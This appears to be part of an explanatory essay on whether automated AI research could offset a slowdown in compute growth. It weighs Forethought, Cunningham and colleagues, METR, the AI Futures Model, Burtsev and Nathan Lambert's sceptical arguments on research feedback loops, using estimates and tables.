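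Forethought's median estimate for r is 1.2. Forethought starts from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. It raises this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes models smarter, and then to 4 to include post-training.

It then lowers the figure to 3 to account for experiment compute that no longer grows, and to 1.7 to account for the loss of easy discoveries that researchers make whenever larger hardware becomes available. Finally, it lowers the figure to 1.2 on the assumption that returns will have worsened by 2030.

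The increases nearly triple the starting figure, and the reductions then remove about 70 per cent of the result. A modest change to any of these adjustments could put r on the other side of 1. Forethought accepts this and gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60 per cent chance that it is above 1.

It also assumes that r falls towards zero as software approaches its physical limits, which it guesses are 6 to 16 factors of ten away. Assuming compute stays fixed, it estimates a 60 per cent chance that full automation would fit more than three years of overall progress into one year, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

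### If each improvement is harder than the last

Full automation could offset a slowdown for a while even if r is below 1. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note on the Alignment Forum whose author set r to 0.7 and kept the other inputs at their median estimates. The model still produced 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with no growth in compute. The author lowers this to about 2.5 years to account for discoveries that AI would already have made in the preceding months. Both figures exceed the one year of progress per year needed to stay on the old trend.

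The result depends heavily on the initial speed-up. With Forethought's median of 8 and an r of 0.7, the same equations give a little under two years of progress in the first year. By the end of that year, algorithms are improving only about twice as fast as in 2020–2024, which is just enough to make up for a complete stop in compute growth. Because progress is faster early on, AI stays ahead of the old trend for two or three years in total. If training compute still grows 1.4x a year, AI stays ahead for about three or four years, not counting the extra experiments and AI researchers that the new chips could run.

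After that, progress depends on compute again. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson calculates how much faster automated research would go in the long run if r is below 1 and compute keeps growing at its old rate. It would go faster for two reasons. The AI research workforce grows faster than the human one did, because both its size and its quality increase with compute. Each improvement also helps AI find the next, which multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − r). With quick best guesses for the inputs, algorithms improve 3.3 times as fast and overall progress is 2.1 times as fast.

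That would easily meet the simple requirement, but only if compute keeps growing at its old rate. In the calculator, every driver of long-run progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute. When compute growth falls from 4x to 1.4x a year, its logarithmic growth rate falls to 24 per cent of its old value. The 3.3 then falls to 0.8, which means algorithms would improve more slowly than they did before automation. In the central case, effective compute would grow at about half its old rate. That is roughly twice the rate it would eventually reach with unassisted research, but far too slow to stay on trend.

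A higher r could keep AI on the old trend indefinitely, even if r were still below 1. Suppose the faster growth of the research workforce would make progress 1.5 times as fast if compute kept growing at its old rate. With compute growing 1.4x a year instead, r would have to be about 0.8 to do this. Forethought's distribution gives a 68 per cent chance that r is at least that high, compared with a 58 per cent chance of a runaway loop.

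### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues approach the same feedback loop through quantities that AI companies could measure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
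- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index
- the number of index points gained per unit of growth in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency

If the product is exactly 1, algorithms keep improving at a constant rate. If it is below 1, progress slows down.

Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio of growth rates at about 1. Their 15 index points for every tenfold increase in efficiency equal 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. The product is therefore greater than 1 if each additional index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

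The gain so far seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent a point over 16 points. An average of 15 per cent a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only people's work, while research effort also depends on compute. With Redwood Research's exponents, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of only 2.1, or about 5 per cent a point.

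However, the gain per point is probably rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made researchers much more productive, whereas going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 hardly did. An average since early 2025 could therefore understate what the newest models add.

Better data would help more than a better formula. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much an increase in models' capability adds to research effort. They also lack reliable estimates of training compute since 2024 and figures on what companies spend to run AI for research. They suggest that companies publish their research spending by type and ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

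CSET's *When AI Builds AI* similarly concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast automated AI research. It notes that nearly all of this evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

### Why offsetting a slowdown takes less

To offset slower compute growth, AI only has to keep progress steady, with some help from compute that is still growing. This is a weaker requirement than the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and the same calibration shows how much weaker.

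On the old trend, effective compute grows 12x a year, which adds about 16 points to the index. If training compute grows only 1.4x a year, algorithms have to improve 8.6x a year to stay on that trend. Research effort then has to grow 8.6x a year, because the calibration assumes that it grows at the same rate as algorithms improve. If staff and compute both grow 1.4x a year, they raise research effort 1.4x, and better AI has to supply the remaining factor of 6.1. That is about 11 per cent for each of the 16 points.

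| Growth in staff and compute | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| Neither grows | 15% |
| Both grow 1.4x a year | 11% |
| Compute grows 1.4x, staff 3x | 10% |

The last row assumes that staff account for a third of research costs. The requirement is then only slightly above the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's staff survey, but about twice the 5 per cent that remains after discounting for compute. On these numbers, AI might offset a slowdown well before it could sustain an acceleration by itself.

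*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also distinguishes fast progress from self-reinforcing progress. Its model compares how much each gain in AI's research ability speeds up later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the first effect is larger, gains compound from one generation of models to the next. A company with more compute or better researchers can progress quickly without reaching this threshold, and a company can cross it unnoticed because gains compound slowly at first.

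Burtsev adds that improvements can compound across the industry even when they wouldn't within any one company, because companies learn from one another. The trend at issue is progress at the frontier as a whole, so no company's feedback loop has to be strong enough to maintain it alone.

### Why the date of the slowdown matters

Most forecasts of full automation assume that compute will keep growing until then. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for example, finds that if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research by 2035, and research output will be 300 to 3,000 times as high. That would far exceed the 33-fold gain in productivity needed by the third year of a slowdown.

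But spending on compute may level off around the end of this decade, before METR's median date for 99 per cent automation. Slower compute growth would push that date back. METR is also very uncertain about how fast algorithms are improving and how much work a given increase in effective compute would automate.

A developer of the AI Futures Model has simulated what happens if compute for training and experiments stops growing. The simulations track two milestones: an automated coder, which can do all of an AI company's coding, and superintelligence, which would far surpass the best humans.

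| Compute stops growing | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Over 5 years |

Stopping growth in 2027 instead of 2029 delays the automated coder by about eight more years. By 2029, the company has had two more years of fast growth and is already close to automating its coding. It keeps all its chips when growth stops, and algorithmic progress slows only gradually, so it can finish the remaining work fairly quickly. If growth stops in 2027, the company still has most of the work left and must do it with far fewer chips than if growth had continued.

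Even with a later stop in compute growth, superintelligence takes about three times as long to reach after coding is automated as it does if compute keeps growing. That doesn't mean progress falls below its old trend, because the simulation without a stop includes a rapid acceleration from AI doing research.

A complete stop is harsher than the slowdown considered here. From 2027 to 2039, growth of 1.4x a year would give a company 57 times as much compute, roughly what it would have had in late 2029 on a 4x trend. The automated coder would therefore arrive before 2039, though the published simulations don't show how much earlier. The simulations also rely on one developer's choice of inputs and leave out AI's contribution to designing better chips.

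AI might also reduce the slowdown in compute growth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that more capable AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on compute. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* adds two slower feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and AI and robots produce more of them. If any of these loops became strong enough soon enough, compute growth might never fall to 1.4x.

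Forecasters surveyed in 2025 didn't expect a very large acceleration this decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In the central case, algorithms would have to improve 5.5 times as fast for that to happen. The simple requirement is only 1.96 times as fast, so a reader can agree with those forecasters and still expect AI to offset the start of a slowdown. By May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

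### The sceptical case

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but doubts that this will cause runaway acceleration, because he expects too much of each gain to be lost.

One source of loss is that AI is best at narrow tasks with a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test. Lambert thinks the best researchers do the harder task of making many ideas work together without damaging the rest of the model. He compares today's excitement with the hype around AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design when he was a doctoral student but never changed his job.

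Adding more AI agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert thinks the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments will ultimately limit progress. People will still have to decide which projects get the chips.

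These are good reasons to doubt a runaway loop, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI could offset a slowdown. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that can't go faster limit how fast the whole job can go. To make research 1.96 times as fast, AI must remove 49 per cent of the time it takes. It must remove 75 per cent for a speed-up of 4 and 88 per cent for a speed-up of 8. Human judgement and slow experiments could easily prevent a speed-up of 8 but still allow one of 1.96.

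In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He predicts that within a few years AI will reliably do many things that it could do only 1 to 5 per cent of the time in 2025, but will not become so intelligent that it transforms whole fields. Software engineering, for example, would still be recognisable.

Linear progress could match the old trend, because Epoch AI's index rises in a roughly straight line when effective compute grows exponentially. But Lambert also expects companies to keep scaling up training compute massively. If friction keeps progress linear even with that scaling, progress would presumably fall below the old trend without it.

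If he is right, companies will devote a growing share of their compute to research agents, but their algorithms won't improve much faster. Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence against this, provided it lasts and isn't mostly due to the use of easily checked tests. At OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI completes has grown more slowly, which fits his view better.

Commenters on the Alignment Forum note raise an objection that bears more directly on a compute slowdown. One asks how AI that has only just matched human researchers could choose experiments so well that it needs half or a quarter as many for each success. Researchers develop that judgement mostly by seeing the results of experiments, which take compute. AI might learn more from each result, because it could study the records of every experiment a company has run, but it would still need new results.

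Another commenter argues that today's models learn deep skills only when a company trains a new version. Fully automated research might then bring little or no speed-up, because even AI that thinks very fast couldn't think much better until the next version was trained. Burtsev's model includes a similar limit. If each gain produces 1.5 times as much improvement in the next generation and a generation takes six months, gains can't compound faster than about 2.2x a year, however much research the company does.

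That commenter expects most of the current speed-up to disappear once compute growth slows. Researchers would use up the easy discoveries that larger experiments had made possible, and harder research would continue at about its usual pace. The simple requirement assumes nearly the opposite, that AI assistance keeps its value when compute becomes scarce.
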